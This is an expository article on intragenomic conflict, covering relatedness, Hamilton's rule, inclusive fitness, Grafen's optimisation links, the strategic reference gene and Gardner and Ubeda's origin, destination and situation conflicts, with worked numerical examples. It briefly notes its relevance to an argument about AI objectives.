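# Intragenomic conflict and whether organisms have a single selected objective

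## Genes, inclusive fitness and the idea of a selected objective

Intragenomic conflict occurs when natural selection favours one value of a trait for some of the genes in a body and a different value for others. It arises mainly because genes in one body can differ in which relatives carry copies of them, so a change that spreads one gene can hold another back. Ågren and Clark (2018) describe an example in *Selfish genetic elements*. In many flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing compartments) are inherited only through the egg, and mutations in some of them stop the plant from producing pollen, which would have carried its other genes but not the mitochondrial ones.

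Biologists long treated the genome as a cohesive unit whose genes work together for the good of the organism. Researchers who study animal behaviour still model a bird or an ant as if its one goal were to maximise its inclusive fitness, a quantity that comes from the theory of helping relatives. Conflict within the genome casts doubt on this picture. Judging how much requires some genetics as well as that theory.

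### Who inherits what

A gene is a stretch of DNA that has a function, usually coding for a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. A gene's position in the genome is its locus, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* compares to a street address. An allele is one of the alternative versions of the DNA that can occur at a locus, so two people can have the same gene but carry different alleles of it.

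Everyday usage confuses genes with alleles, which causes problems in the study of intragenomic conflict. Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, define a gene as a single physical piece of nucleic acid. An allele is a type with copies in thousands of bodies, some inherited from mothers and some from fathers, so only a gene in the physical sense has a single parent of origin.

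Human body cells have 46 chromosomes in the nucleus. Of these, 22 pairs are autosomes, which are the numbered chromosomes, and one pair is the sex chromosomes, usually XX in females and XY in males. Mitochondria, which lie outside the nucleus, have their own small circular chromosome. Autosomes, sex chromosomes and mitochondrial chromosomes follow different rules of inheritance.

| Part of the genome | Who passes it on | Source of a son's copy | Source of a daughter's copy |
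|---|---|---|---|
| Autosomes | Both parents, to every child | One of each pair from each parent | One of each pair from each parent |
| X chromosome | Mothers to every child, fathers to daughters only | Mother | One from each parent |
| Y chromosome | Fathers to sons only | Father | None |
| Mitochondrial DNA | Mothers to every child | Mother | Mother |

A man does not pass his mitochondrial DNA to his children or his X chromosome to his sons. When there are equal numbers of males and females, two thirds of all X chromosomes are in females.

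Meiosis is the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm. The cell copies its chromosomes, the members of each pair swap segments, and two rounds of division leave cells with one set of chromosomes instead of two. A parent with two different alleles at a locus on the autosomes, which make up most of the genome, therefore has an even chance of passing on either one. This is Mendel's law of segregation, and it is why biologists sometimes call meiosis "fair".

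In humans, the two alleles at a locus seem to have very nearly equal chances of being passed on. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, analysed the DNA of 41,189 individual sperm from 25 men and looked for alleles that appeared more often than expected. The counts matched what tossing a coin would produce. Their method could not detect bias in eggs or bias that arises after sperm have formed, and a sample of 25 men would probably miss a rare biased allele, so one may exist. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, found 50.2% males among 76,445 people in Utah genealogies, but also one male line with 60 sons in 89 births, which would fit a Y chromosome that is passed on more than half the time. Geneticists have documented alleles with this kind of advantage in nearly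 all of the classic laboratory organisms.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Parents pass copies of the same genes to several children, so a gene can spread through bodies other than the one it is in. Relatedness measures how likely a relative is to carry such copies. If a woman inherited an autosomal gene from her mother, the chance that her full brother has it too is 1/2, because their mother had two copies at that locus and gave him one of them at random. The same reasoning applies if the gene came from her father, so the relatedness of full siblings is 1/2. If the brother shares only her mother, there is a 1/2 chance that her gene came from their mother and then a 1/2 chance that he inherited it too, so their relatedness is 1/4. The relatedness of first cousins is 1/8.

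The general definition that biologists use goes back to the British evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, called two genes identical by descent when both are copies of one gene in a shared ancestor. Let c₂ be the probability that both of a relative's genes at a locus are identical by descent with the actor's, and c₁ the probability that exactly one is. Then relatedness is

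r = c₂ + ½c₁

For full siblings c₂ is 1/4 and c₁ is 1/2, which gives 1/2 again.

People are often puzzled that a sister is related by only a half when any two humans share nearly all of their DNA sequence. The explanation lies in Hamilton's algebra, which splits the effect of an act on a relative's reproduction into two parts. A fraction r of the extra offspring's genes counts as copies of the actor's own, and the remaining 1 − r consists of genes in the same proportions as the population already has them. This remainder makes the population larger but does not affect which variants become more common. Hamilton called it the diluting effect.

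Relatedness is also measured relative to the actor itself. Modellers start, as in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, a 2023 guide to the method, with the probability that two alleles, one drawn at random from each of two individuals, are identical by descent. For full siblings this probability is 1/4. Two random draws from the actor itself, with the first allele replaced before the second draw, match with probability 1/2 if there is no inbreeding. Dividing both probabilities by this 1/2 gives full siblings their familiar relatedness of 1/2 and the actor a relatedness to itself of 1.

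Hamilton's rule puts relatedness to work. Let c be the number of offspring that an act costs the actor, and b the number that it adds for the recipient. Selection favours the act when

−c + rb > 0

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to feed its sister's brood, and the sister raises three more chicks as a result. With r = 1/2, the sum is −1 + (1/2 × 3) = +0.5. Selection favours helping because a rare variant that causes the bird to help gains more copies than it loses. The chick the bird gives up would have inherited the variant with probability 1/2, so helping loses half a copy on average. The sister carries the variant with probability 1/2 and passes it to each extra chick with probability 1/2, so the three extra chicks add three quarters of a copy on average. If the sister had raised only one extra chick, the sum would have been −0.5 and the variant would have declined.

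Helping a full sibling therefore breaks even when the sibling gains two offspring for each one the helper loses. The ratio is four for a half-sibling and eight for a first cousin. Hamilton illustrated this by saying that an animal in his model would give its life to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins.

Strictly, though, the r in the rule belongs to a gene, and genes in different parts of the genome can have different values of r for the same relative. Gardner and Ubeda work through the case of a male whose mother has children by many fathers. For a gene on his autosomes, relatedness to those maternal siblings is 1/4. A gene on his X certainly came from his mother, so its relatedness to them is 1/2. If he has 0.3 fewer offspring for every one that they gain from his help, selection on the X favours helping and selection on the autosomes opposes it, though both kinds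 of gene are in the same cells.

Hamilton derived his rule for a simplified organism that breeds once and mates at random, and his use of r was a good approximation only when selection is slow. Biologists still argue over how far the rule extends. In response to that dispute, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, offers a broader version meant to cover more of the ways in which one animal's behaviour can affect another's reproduction. The simple form is enough for most of what follows.

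### Inclusive fitness

Before Hamilton, theorists mostly measured fitness by the number of adult offspring an individual leaves, and on that measure helping a sister looks like a loss. Hamilton wanted a quantity that would do for social behaviour what ordinary fitness did for everything else. He started with an individual's personal output of offspring, which is "first stripped and then augmented". Stripping removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm. Augmenting adds the individual's own effects, helpful or harmful, on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness.

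Suppose the same bird belongs to a species in which helping is rare, and that it would have raised four chicks on its own. It loses one by feeding its sister's brood but gains two through a brother's help, so it ends the season with five. Stripping removes the two chicks due to the brother's help, leaving three. Augmenting adds half of the three extra chicks its sister raised because of the bird's help, or 1.5. The total is 4.5, compared with 4 if the bird had never helped, and the difference of 0.5 matches the earlier result from Hamilton's rule.

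Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain stripping as a way of counting each offspring only once. The brother already gets credit for the two chicks he made possible, so crediting them to the bird as well would overstate the advantage of helping. Inclusive fitness is an actor's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness.

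Hamilton then asked whether selection increases inclusive fitness. For acts that benefit neighbours, he proved that the population's average inclusive fitness always rises under the conditions of his model. For harmful acts, he could show only that each generation's change is roughly in the direction of higher inclusive fitness and may overshoot. From this he drew the conclusion that made the idea famous, that species should evolve until each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964), he expressed the same idea in a form he called unrigorous, saying that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness. The words "appears" and "seem" are important qualifications.

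### What "objective" can mean

People who speak of evolution's objective, or an animal's, may have any of several things in mind, and the word hides the difference.

In one sense, a selected objective is whatever makes a gene variant spread. We can measure spread by counting copies from one generation to the next, and a variant can spread without any organism being well designed. The philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch illustrates this with sickle-cell anaemia in *Fitness maximization*. Where malaria is common, an allele that causes the anaemia in people with two copies persists because a single copy protects against malaria. Selection alone holds the allele at a stable frequency, at which some people always have the anaemia and others always lack the protection.

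Another is what an organism looks designed to do. When behavioural ecologists ask why a bird lays four eggs and not six, they treat the bird as if it were choosing the best available option, and they test the resulting prediction. Birch stresses that this attributes no reasoning to the animal, and the method applies to plants as well as chimpanzees. Here, "selected objective" means the quantity that natural selection makes an organism, or a gene, look designed to maximise. Inclusive fitness is the usual candidate for organisms.

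Explaining the design of whole bodies takes a step beyond explaining the spread of variants. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, point out that a model of one gene can use a relatedness specific to that gene, whereas an organism's inclusive fitness needs a relatedness that holds, at least roughly, across the genome. This condition fails for the male with an X chromosome and maternal half-siblings, because his relatedness to them differs between his autosomes and his X. A single inclusive fitness for the whole animal has to use one of the two values or some average.

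A motive is what a mind actually pursues, such as food, sex or status, and it can differ greatly from the selected objective. In the classic statement of this difference, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out inherited adaptations and do not themselves aim at fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates their point with taste. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate. Someone eating a third bar is following a motive that once served inclusive fitness and may no longer do so.

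An organism's motives would differ from its selected objective even if all its genes gained from the same outcomes. Intragenomic conflict raises the separate and prior question of whether the organism has a single selected objective.

As shorthand, biologists often say that genes "disagree" or have "interests". Gardner and Ubeda state explicitly that nucleic acids do not literally have agendas. Variants with certain effects leave more copies, so the ones that accumulate look as though they had been striving for those effects. Richard Dawkins, who popularised this way of speaking in *The Selfish Gene*, allowed it on condition that one could always translate it back into respectable terms. Two genes "disagree" about a trait when selection would move the trait one way if the first gene alone controlled it and the opposite way if the second alone did.

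An argument about artificial intelligence assumes that an organism can have a single selected objective, even though selection can favour conflicting effects in its genes. According to this argument, evolution had one simple objective, inclusive fitness, but failed to instil it in human minds, and AI developers may likewise fail to instil the objectives they choose.

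## The view that each organism has one objective

Behavioural ecologists, who study how selection shapes what animals do, assume that each organism has a single selected objective, its inclusive fitness. Thomas Scott and Stuart West, two of the main defenders of this assumption, credit it in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019) with explaining much of how animals forage, compete for mates, care for their young, divide their effort between sons and daughters, and cooperate. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, two other main defenders, tried to give it a mathematical foundation.

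### What the assumption is for

Young animals often leave their birth group even though the journey may kill them. Wild and West use a simple model of this to show what inclusive fitness adds. An animal that survives the journey competes for a breeding place in its new group on the same terms as at home, so it takes a risk by leaving and gains nothing for itself, but it reduces the competition that its relatives face. When nobody else leaves, the effect of leaving on inclusive fitness is proportional to r − μ, where r is the animal's relatedness to the other young in its group and μ is its chance of dying on the way. If r is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, selection favours leaving. Competition among kin is therefore a possible reason for the trait, and biologists can check in the field whether more animals leave where groups consist of closer relatives.

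Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, defend the assumption largely on practical grounds. A researcher needs to know only how a trait affects reproduction and how closely the animals are related, which a family tree usually shows. The researcher doesn't need to know which genes are behind the trait. Levin and Grafen concede that a plain count of offspring predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. But they argue that an animal cannot control how much help its relatives give it, so it could not look designed to maximise a count that includes the results of that help.

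This view does not require organisms to be perfectly adapted. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, says that organisms appear as if maximising fitness were their purpose, which does not mean that they achieve it. Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, distinguishes the method of treating the design of organisms as the thing to explain from the claim about nature that selection reliably brings organisms close to the best available design. Birch doubts the claim about nature, because steady improvement depends on a stable environment, on how strongly chance affects gene frequencies and on how genes build the trait. A biologist could use the method successfully and still doubt that organisms have one selected objective. Grafen's mathematics bears on the claim about nature.

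### From gene frequencies to a maximising individual

Grafen's starting point was an equation by George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory late in life. It splits any evolutionary change into two parts, and *Price's equation made clear* describes uses for it well outside biology. For the frequency of an allele, it reads

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the allele's share of individual i's genes at the locus, which is 0, ½ or 1. wᵢ is the number of i's eggs or sperm that reach the next generation, and Δpᵢ is the allele's share of those eggs or sperm minus its share in i's body. Bars mark population averages, and Δp̄ is the change in the allele's overall frequency. The first term on the right is a covariance, which is positive when carriers of the allele reproduce more than other individuals. The second is a population average, which is positive when individuals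 pass the allele on more often than under fair inheritance.

Suppose that two of four individuals have one copy of an allele and the other two have none, so its frequency is 1/4. Each carrier contributes three eggs or sperm to the next generation and each non-carrier contributes one. With fair meiosis, half of the carriers' six contributions contain the allele, so its frequency among all eight contributions rises to 3/8. The covariance is 0.25 and the second term is zero, so dividing 0.25 by the average contribution of 2 gives the rise of 1/8.

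Now suppose the allele gets into every egg or sperm its carriers produce, but harms them, so that they contribute three each while non-carriers contribute five. The allele is in six of the sixteen contributions, which is 3/8 again. The covariance is now −0.25 and the second term is +0.75. The allele spreads as fast as before, though its carriers now reproduce less than non-carriers.

Grafen's link to the organism requires the second term to be zero. When it is, every allele at every locus rises or falls in frequency according only to its covariance with the same wᵢ, the reproductive success of the whole individual.

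In the geneticist Ronald Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection, the change in average fitness due to selection equals a variance, which cannot be negative. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that only this part of evolutionary change should count as natural selection. Selection in this sense can only increase average fitness, even if a worsening environment cancels the gain. Grafen tests whether a measure isolates selection by supposing that all genotypes are equally fit and checking that the measure is zero. The test relies on fair meiosis, because an allele with a transmission advantage would become more common even if every individual left the same number of offspring.

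A population in which the best reproducers spread their genes is still some way from an organism with an objective. To close the gap, Grafen set beside Price's equation an optimisation programme of the kind that economists use, with an agent, a set of options and a quantity to maximise. The agent is an individual organism, and its options are the traits it could develop. In his 2006 paper *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, the quantity is inclusive fitness. He proved four links between the two pieces of mathematics:

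1. If every individual does as well as it can, selection changes no allele's frequency, and no new variant could spread by causing different traits.
2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection again changes nothing, but some new variant could spread.
3. If some individuals come closer to the best than others, each allele changes in frequency according to its covariance with how close its carriers come.
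4. If selection changes nothing and no new variant could spread, every individual is doing as well as it can.

The fourth link justifies biologists' habit of treating animals as maximisers. It starts from a population in which selection can produce no further change and concludes that the individuals act as if they were choosing the best option. It does not show that any real population reaches that state, and critics dispute how much the four links prove.

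The links also assume that individuals have the same options and that the effects of their social acts add up. The second assumption fails if, for instance, two hunters together catch more than twice what one would alone, since it is then unclear which hunter's inclusive fitness should include the surplus. Levin and Grafen accept this difficulty, but in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021) they recover maximisation in two models that had failed to show it, partly by letting individuals choose each option with some probability. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, another paper from Grafen's project, extends Price's equation and Fisher's theorem to fluctuating environments but does not establish maximisation, which had needed further assumptions about genetics.

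The assumption that matters for intragenomic conflict is fair inheritance. It excludes meiotic drive from the start, so the links cannot show that organisms keep a single objective despite drive. Hamilton's original model was even narrower, covering only autosomal genes.

Levin and Grafen justify the omission by arguing that most loci experience selection in the same direction, and that the rest of the genome tends to silence those that do not. They describe the good of the organism as shorthand for the good of the majority of its genes. Scott and West add that many driving alleles do not conflict with other genes over the traits of the body. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a driver called SD spreads by disrupting the development of sperm that lack it. Any harm SD does to the fly also reduces its own spread, so selection on SD itself favours a healthy fly.

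### The strategic reference gene

If the organism's good is the good of most of its genes, a theory of the organism needs a way to measure that good. Fromhage and Jennions imagine a gene variant that stands in for the majority, which they call the strategic reference gene. The organism carries this variant, which is rare in the population, follows Mendel's rules of inheritance, and is rarely or never active. Its rarity makes its copies easy to count. Since it hardly ever affects the body, it benefits from whatever traits help ordinary genes spread. The organism's selected objective is then to leave as many copies of this gene as possible.

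On average, each of the organism's own offspring carries half a copy, and each extra offspring it enables a relative to have carries r/2. Maximising copies therefore means maximising the organism's own offspring plus r times the offspring it adds for relatives. Fromhage and Jennions call this sum "folk" inclusive fitness, because many textbooks define inclusive fitness this way and leave out Hamilton's stripping. The bird in the earlier example raised five chicks and helped its sister raise three more, so its folk total is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, compared with 4.5 on Hamilton's definition.

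Wild and West object that this sum brings back the double counting that stripping prevents. They show that careless use of it implies that selection favours helping a full sibling whenever b is greater than c, when in fact b must be more than twice c. As a remedy, Fromhage and Jennions ask what would change if this one organism behaved differently and its neighbours did not. If the bird had not helped, it would have raised six chicks, including the two from its brother's help, for a total of 6. Helping therefore adds 0.5, as it does on Hamilton's definition. Wild and West reply that the remedy simply leads back to inclusive fitness.

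Their disagreement does not resolve the problem of internal conflict, because both definitions use a single relatedness for the whole animal. Both sides also believe that organisms have an objective of this general kind.

Fromhage and Jennions define away part of the problem of intragenomic conflict. They require the reference gene to follow Mendel's rules, so anything a driving allele gains by breaking those rules is not part of the organism's objective. No amount of meiotic drive in nature could therefore show that the organism lacks an objective. They treat the X chromosome similarly. For a male whose mother has children by many fathers, a reference gene on the autosomes has a relatedness of 1/4 to his maternal siblings, and the value of 1/2 for genes on his X is left out.

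Fromhage and Jennions also make the empirical claim that evolution moves traits towards this objective in the long run. When a gene spreads by harming the rest of the genome, selection favours mutations at any other locus that weaken its effect. Such mutations should arise fairly easily, since a complex trait depends on many parts and is easier to break than to build. A trait that serves most genes can instead accumulate improvements from all over the genome. Fromhage and Jennions give the example of a father who kills his daughters to feed his sons. A gene on his Y chromosome could gain from this, because only sons inherit it, but they expect biologists never to see such behaviour because selection on other genes would suppress it.

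The reference gene is best understood as a standard of measurement. A biologist can use it to say what trait value would suit genes with ordinary inheritance and how far a real animal is from that value. The definition does not determine how close animals come.

### The paradox of the organism

Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, describe a "paradox of the organism", in which organisms function as coherent, purposeful wholes even though parts of them, such as selfish genetic elements and cancer cells, could erode them from within. Ågren and Patten later edited a book on the subject, *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025). In its opening chapter, "Resolving the Paradox of the Organism with Inclusive Fitness", Scott and West argue that inclusive fitness theory, which selfish genes seem to threaten, explains why organisms hold together.

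The two have argued for this elsewhere, starting from the fact that biologists can calculate inclusive fitness for a gene as well as for an organism, and so can work out when genes in one body will favour different outcomes. West and Wild argue that genes usually favour the same outcome, because common ancestry gives most of them the same relatedness to any given relative. This allows adaptations that need contributions from many genes to evolve. Where genes do favour different outcomes, Scott and West rely on suppression, and their 2019 model suggests that the genes that distort a trait most are also the most likely to provoke suppression. In a plain-language account of that paper, they conclude that this is why the assumption of fitness maximisation has served biologists so well despite widespread selfish elements.

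Another contributor to the book, a biologist, would regard selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism and its interests, according to Publishers Weekly's 2025 review of *The Paradox of the Organism*. This protects the single objective by definition, much as the Mendelian condition does for the reference gene. Scott and West's argument is easier to refute, because it would fail if suppression were weak or slow.

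### What would count against the view

The view requires most traits to stay close to the values that benefit the majority of an organism's genes. Its holders already expect some selfish genes and some badly designed animals, so discovering another of either would not refute it.

The successful predictions of behavioural ecology support the view that each organism has one objective less than one might think. If all of a bird's genes gain from the same number of eggs, then a model of the bird and a model of any one of its genes predict the same number, so a successful prediction doesn't favour either model. The informative traits are those for which different values benefit different genes. Scott and West single out the sex ratio, which many selfish elements are known to distort. Models in which parents maximise their own fitness have nonetheless explained a wide range of natural sex ratios.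 This is good evidence for the view, though it would be stronger if biologists knew that distorters had been active in the species where the models succeed.

If a few genes had kept a trait far from the value best for the majority of genes over a very long period, that would be evidence against the view. But Fromhage and Jennions don't specify how long "the long run" is, so a defender could answer any counterexample by saying that suppression had not happened yet. Scott and West recognize this problem, and note that traits might stay distorted if new selfish elements kept arising while suppressors spread slowly. Testing the view therefore requires an estimate of how often selfish elements arise and how fast suppressors spread.

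A disagreement among genes that all obey Mendel's rules would be harder to accommodate. Some genes are active only when they come from the mother, and others only when they come from the father, a pattern called genomic imprinting. If a child has a half-sibling who shares only its mother, the child's maternal genes have a relatedness of 1/2 to the half-sibling and its paternal genes have a relatedness of 0. A reference gene has the average, 1/4, which is also the right value for genes that act the same way whichever parent they came from.

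Most genes are unimprinted, so selection on most genes does favour the amount of help based on average relatedness. But each of these genes came from one parent or the other, and if it became imprinted, selection on it would favour a different amount of help for the half-sibling. The definition of the reference gene does not explain why genes should stay unimprinted. If imprinted genes shifted growth or behaviour far from the value that suits the average, defenders of a single objective could not attribute the shift to biased inheritance, because all the genes involved would have been inherited fairly.

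## The view that genes have objectives and organisms are compromises

A child's maternal and paternal genes can benefit from the child giving different amounts of help to a half-sibling, even though the child inherited all of them fairly. Some biologists conclude from cases like this that objectives belong to genes and not to organisms. On their view, selection makes each gene look designed to leave copies of itself, and a body's traits result from many genes whose objectives mostly coincide but sometimes differ.

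### The selfish gene and the paradox of the organism

This view grew out of *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) by the American biologist George Williams, and Dawkins made it famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It starts from the fact that every organism dies and sex breaks up its combination of genes, while copies of a gene can persist for many generations. Gene-centred biologists therefore distinguish replicators, usually genes, from the vehicles that carry them, usually organisms, as Ågren and Clark explain.

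Geneticists already knew of DNA that fit this description. In 1945 the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren argued that certain extra chromosomes in plants do nothing for the plant and persist because they "need only be useful to themselves". In 1980 two papers in *Nature*, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued that much of the DNA in animals and plants persists in the same way. DNA can spread without benefiting the organism if it causes itself to be copied often enough.

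If selection favors genes that spread, it is strange that bodies work as well as they do. Dawkins named this puzzle in *Parasites, desiderata lists and the paradox of the organism* (1990). His answer, which he had already given in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, was that nearly all the genes in a body leave it by the same route, in eggs or sperm. Even a gene that helps to build the liver is passed on this way, so it gains, as the others do, from a body that survives and reproduces.

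This explains cooperation only among genes that are passed on by the same route and with the same chances. Mitochondrial genes are passed on only through eggs, and a driving allele gets into more than its share of eggs or sperm. Such genes benefit less from the traits that benefit the others.

### Sets of genes that gain from the same traits

Cosmides and Tooby, who later drew the distinction between an organism's motives and its fitness, had by then worked out much of what follows when genes leave a body by different routes. Cosmides and Tooby (1981), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, divided the genome into sets that they called coreplicons. The genes in a coreplicon replicate together, and the same trait values maximise the fitness of all of them. They listed five:

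1. autosomal genes
2. genes outside the nucleus that mothers pass on, such as those in mitochondria
3. genes outside the nucleus that fathers pass on, in species that have them
4. chromosomes that determine maleness, such as the human Y
5. chromosomes that determine femaleness

Two coreplicons conflict over a trait to the extent that a change which helps one spread hinders the other. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes both need a living cell, so much of the cell's chemistry causes no conflict between them. They conflict most over sex and reproduction. A mitochondrial gene spreads through daughters but not sons, while an autosomal gene can spread through either, so no sex ratio is best for both.

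This difference can harm men. If a mitochondrial mutation harms men but not women, the harm barely slows the mutation's spread, because men don't pass on their mitochondria. But the harm does reduce the reproduction of the men's autosomal genes. Ågren and Clark describe a case in Quebec, where many people descend from a woman who arrived from France in the seventeenth century with a mitochondrial mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mostly affects men.

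Egbert Leigh proposed in 1977 that the rest of the genome would act as a "parliament of the genes" and neutralise any part that worked against it. Cosmides and Tooby doubted this. Because genes influence development so unevenly, Cosmides and Tooby saw no reason why every harmful mutation should have an equal and opposite mutation available to cancel it. For example, the *transformer* mutation in fruit flies turns females into sterile males, overriding the effects of many genes, and a virus with very little DNA can redirect a whole cell into making more viruses.

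These examples show that a small piece of DNA can have a large effect. They are weaker evidence that genes benefit from harming the bodies that carry them, since a fly made sterile by a *transformer* mutation passes on no copies of it. Pollen sterility is a better example, because the mitochondrial genes that cause it do benefit. Cosmides and Tooby admitted that nobody could yet predict which genes would prevail. They expected a continuing contest whose result would depend on the order in which mutations happened to arise and on the organism's environment.

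By 2006 there were enough examples to fill a large book, *Genes in Conflict* by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, the first book-length account of selfish genetic elements. It includes drivers, extra chromosomes, imprinted genes and stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Evidence has accumulated since. In a special series of two genetics journals, Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) describe selfish elements as widespread across the tree of life, though biologists once considered them oddities.

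Counting selfish elements doesn't measure how far bodies are compromises, because an element that copies itself into an unused part of the genome may change no trait. Biologists needed a general definition of conflict to identify the traits over which genes conflict, and Burt and Trivers had not given one.

### A gene's inclusive fitness

Grafen's mathematics gives the organism an objective only if inheritance is fair. Gardner and Welch dropped that condition in *A formal theory of the selfish gene* (2011) by applying Price's equation to genes. They defined a gene's fitness as the number of places its copies fill in the next generation.

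In the earlier example of a driving allele, the covariance among the four individuals was −0.25, so the allele rose only because of unfair inheritance. Among the eight genes at the locus, the two driving copies leave three descendants each, their two partners leave none, and the four genes in non-carriers leave 2.5 each on average. The covariance among genes is +0.25, and dividing it by the average of two descendants per gene gives the same rise of 1/8. The equation's second term is zero. Selection among genes therefore favours the allele even though selection among individuals opposes it.

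Gardner and Welch then connected this equation to an optimisation programme, as Grafen had done for organisms, but with the gene as the agent. When genes affect each other's reproduction, each gene looks designed to maximise its own inclusive fitness.

Gardner and Ubeda built their definition of conflict on this result. They imagine that a single gene, a, has complete control of a trait, and they number the individuals whom the trait affects, with 0 for the gene's own carrier. A change in the trait then alters the gene's inclusive fitness by

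ΔH(a) = Σ Δα(a, j) × r(a, j)

Here Δα(a, j) is the expected effect of the change on individual j's reproduction, and r(a, j) is the relatedness of gene a to j. The sum runs over everyone affected, including descendants who do not exist yet. Selection on the gene favours the change when the sum is positive. If the change only lowers the carrier's reproduction by c and raises one relative's by b, the sum is −c + rb, and this condition is Hamilton's rule for that gene.

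The sum can then be worked out for a second gene, b, in the same body. Each gene has a best value of the trait, the one at which its own inclusive fitness is highest, and intragenomic conflict exists when

π\*(a) ≠ π\*(b)

where π\* stands for the best value. It isn't enough for the two sums to differ. If a helpful act is very cheap, two genes may gain different amounts from it and still both gain, so selection on each favours the act.

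Conflict is harder to avoid when a trait can vary by degrees. Suppose a male can give up x of his own offspring to give his maternal half-siblings 4√x extra offspring in total. His autosomal genes have a relatedness of 1/4 to these half-siblings, so their sum is −x + √x, which is highest when x is 0.25. His X-linked genes have a relatedness of 1/2, so their sum is −x + 2√x, which is highest when x is 1. Selection on both sets of genes favours some help, but the best amount for the X is four times the best amount for the autosomes. If both sets influenced his behaviour, he might give an amount of help somewhere in between, which would literally be a compromise.

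Gardner and Ubeda's method finds the two ends of this range but does not predict where in it the animal will end up. That depends on how much influence each gene has over the trait.

### Why the gene is a physical copy

Dawkins's selfish gene is a type, made up of all the copies of an allele, whereas Gardner and Ubeda's is a single physical copy inherited from one parent.

Whether a gene counts as selfish depends on this choice. A gene that causes the bird in the earlier example to help its sister is selfish in Dawkins's sense, because the type gains copies, but altruistic in Gardner and Ubeda's sense, because the particular piece of DNA in the helper's cells leaves fewer direct descendants than it would have otherwise. The change in the gene's frequency is the same under both definitions.

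Defining the genome physically also limits intragenomic conflict to conflict within one body. If "the genome" meant the genes of a whole species, intragenomic conflict would include conflicts between mates, between siblings, and between parents and offspring, which most biologists treat as separate. Still, the allele can remain the unit even when its effects depend on which parent it came from. The evolutionary biologist David Haig, whose theory of imprinting appears in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten 2022), treats imprinted expression as an allele's conditional strategy, with one effect when the allele comes from the mother and another when it comes from the father.

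### Origin, destination and situation

In Gardner and Ubeda's formula, two genes can have different sums only if they differ in their relatedness to the same individual or in their expected effects on reproduction. Gardner and Ubeda separate differences in relatedness to the carrier's descendants from differences in relatedness to other individuals. Together with differences in expected effects, this gives three kinds of conflict. They illustrate these with a male's autosomal and X-linked genes, where C is the loss a trait causes him and B is the benefit it brings.

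| Trait of the male | Kind of conflict | Autosomal genes gain if C/B is below | X-linked genes gain if C/B is below | Conflict when C/B is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping his mother's other children | Origin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| Caring for his daughters | Destination | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1 |
| Growing a costly ornament | Situation | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/2 |

Origin conflict arises between genes that came from different ancestors, such as the male's X and many of his autosomal genes. The autosomal genes he got from his mother and those he got from his father also came from different ancestors, which is why imprinted genes belong in this category.

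Destination conflict arises when genes have different chances of reaching a descendant. A male passes his X to every daughter and to no son. His X-linked genes therefore have a relatedness of 1 to his daughters, so selection on those genes weights a daughter as heavily as the male himself.

That figure can look wrong, because a daughter has two X chromosomes and only one is his. Gardner and Ubeda calculate relatedness in a way that takes account of this:

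r(a, j) = [v(j) × p(j)] / [v(0) × p(0)]

The p terms are the probabilities that a gene drawn at random from the same locus, in j or in the carrier, is identical by descent with a. The v terms are reproductive values, the expected contribution of an individual's genes at that locus to the distant future. A gene drawn from the daughter's two X chromosomes matches her father's with probability 1/2, and one drawn from his single X matches with probability 1. She has twice his reproductive value at the locus because she has twice as many X chromosomes, so the result is (2 × 1/2) / (1 × 1) = 1. For an autosomal gene, both individuals have the same reproductive value and the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2, which gives the usual 1/2.

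If caring for a daughter reduces the male's own offspring by 0.7 for every one that she gains, the net effect on inclusive fitness is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2 for his autosomal genes and −0.7 + 1 = +0.3 for genes on his X. Caring for a son at the expense of his own reproduction would only reduce the inclusive fitness of genes on his X, because his X has a relatedness of 0 to a son.

Situation conflict is less intuitive. Suppose an ornament attracts predators to both males and females that grow it but brings extra matings only to males. A gene that causes the ornament loses C in every carrier and gains B only in males, so its average gain is −C + mB, where m is the chance that its carrier is male. When the sexes are equally common, m is 1/2 for an autosomal gene and 1/3 for an X-linked gene, because two thirds of X chromosomes are in females. If C is 0.4 and B is 1, the autosomal gene gains 0.1 on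 average and the X-linked gene loses about 0.07.

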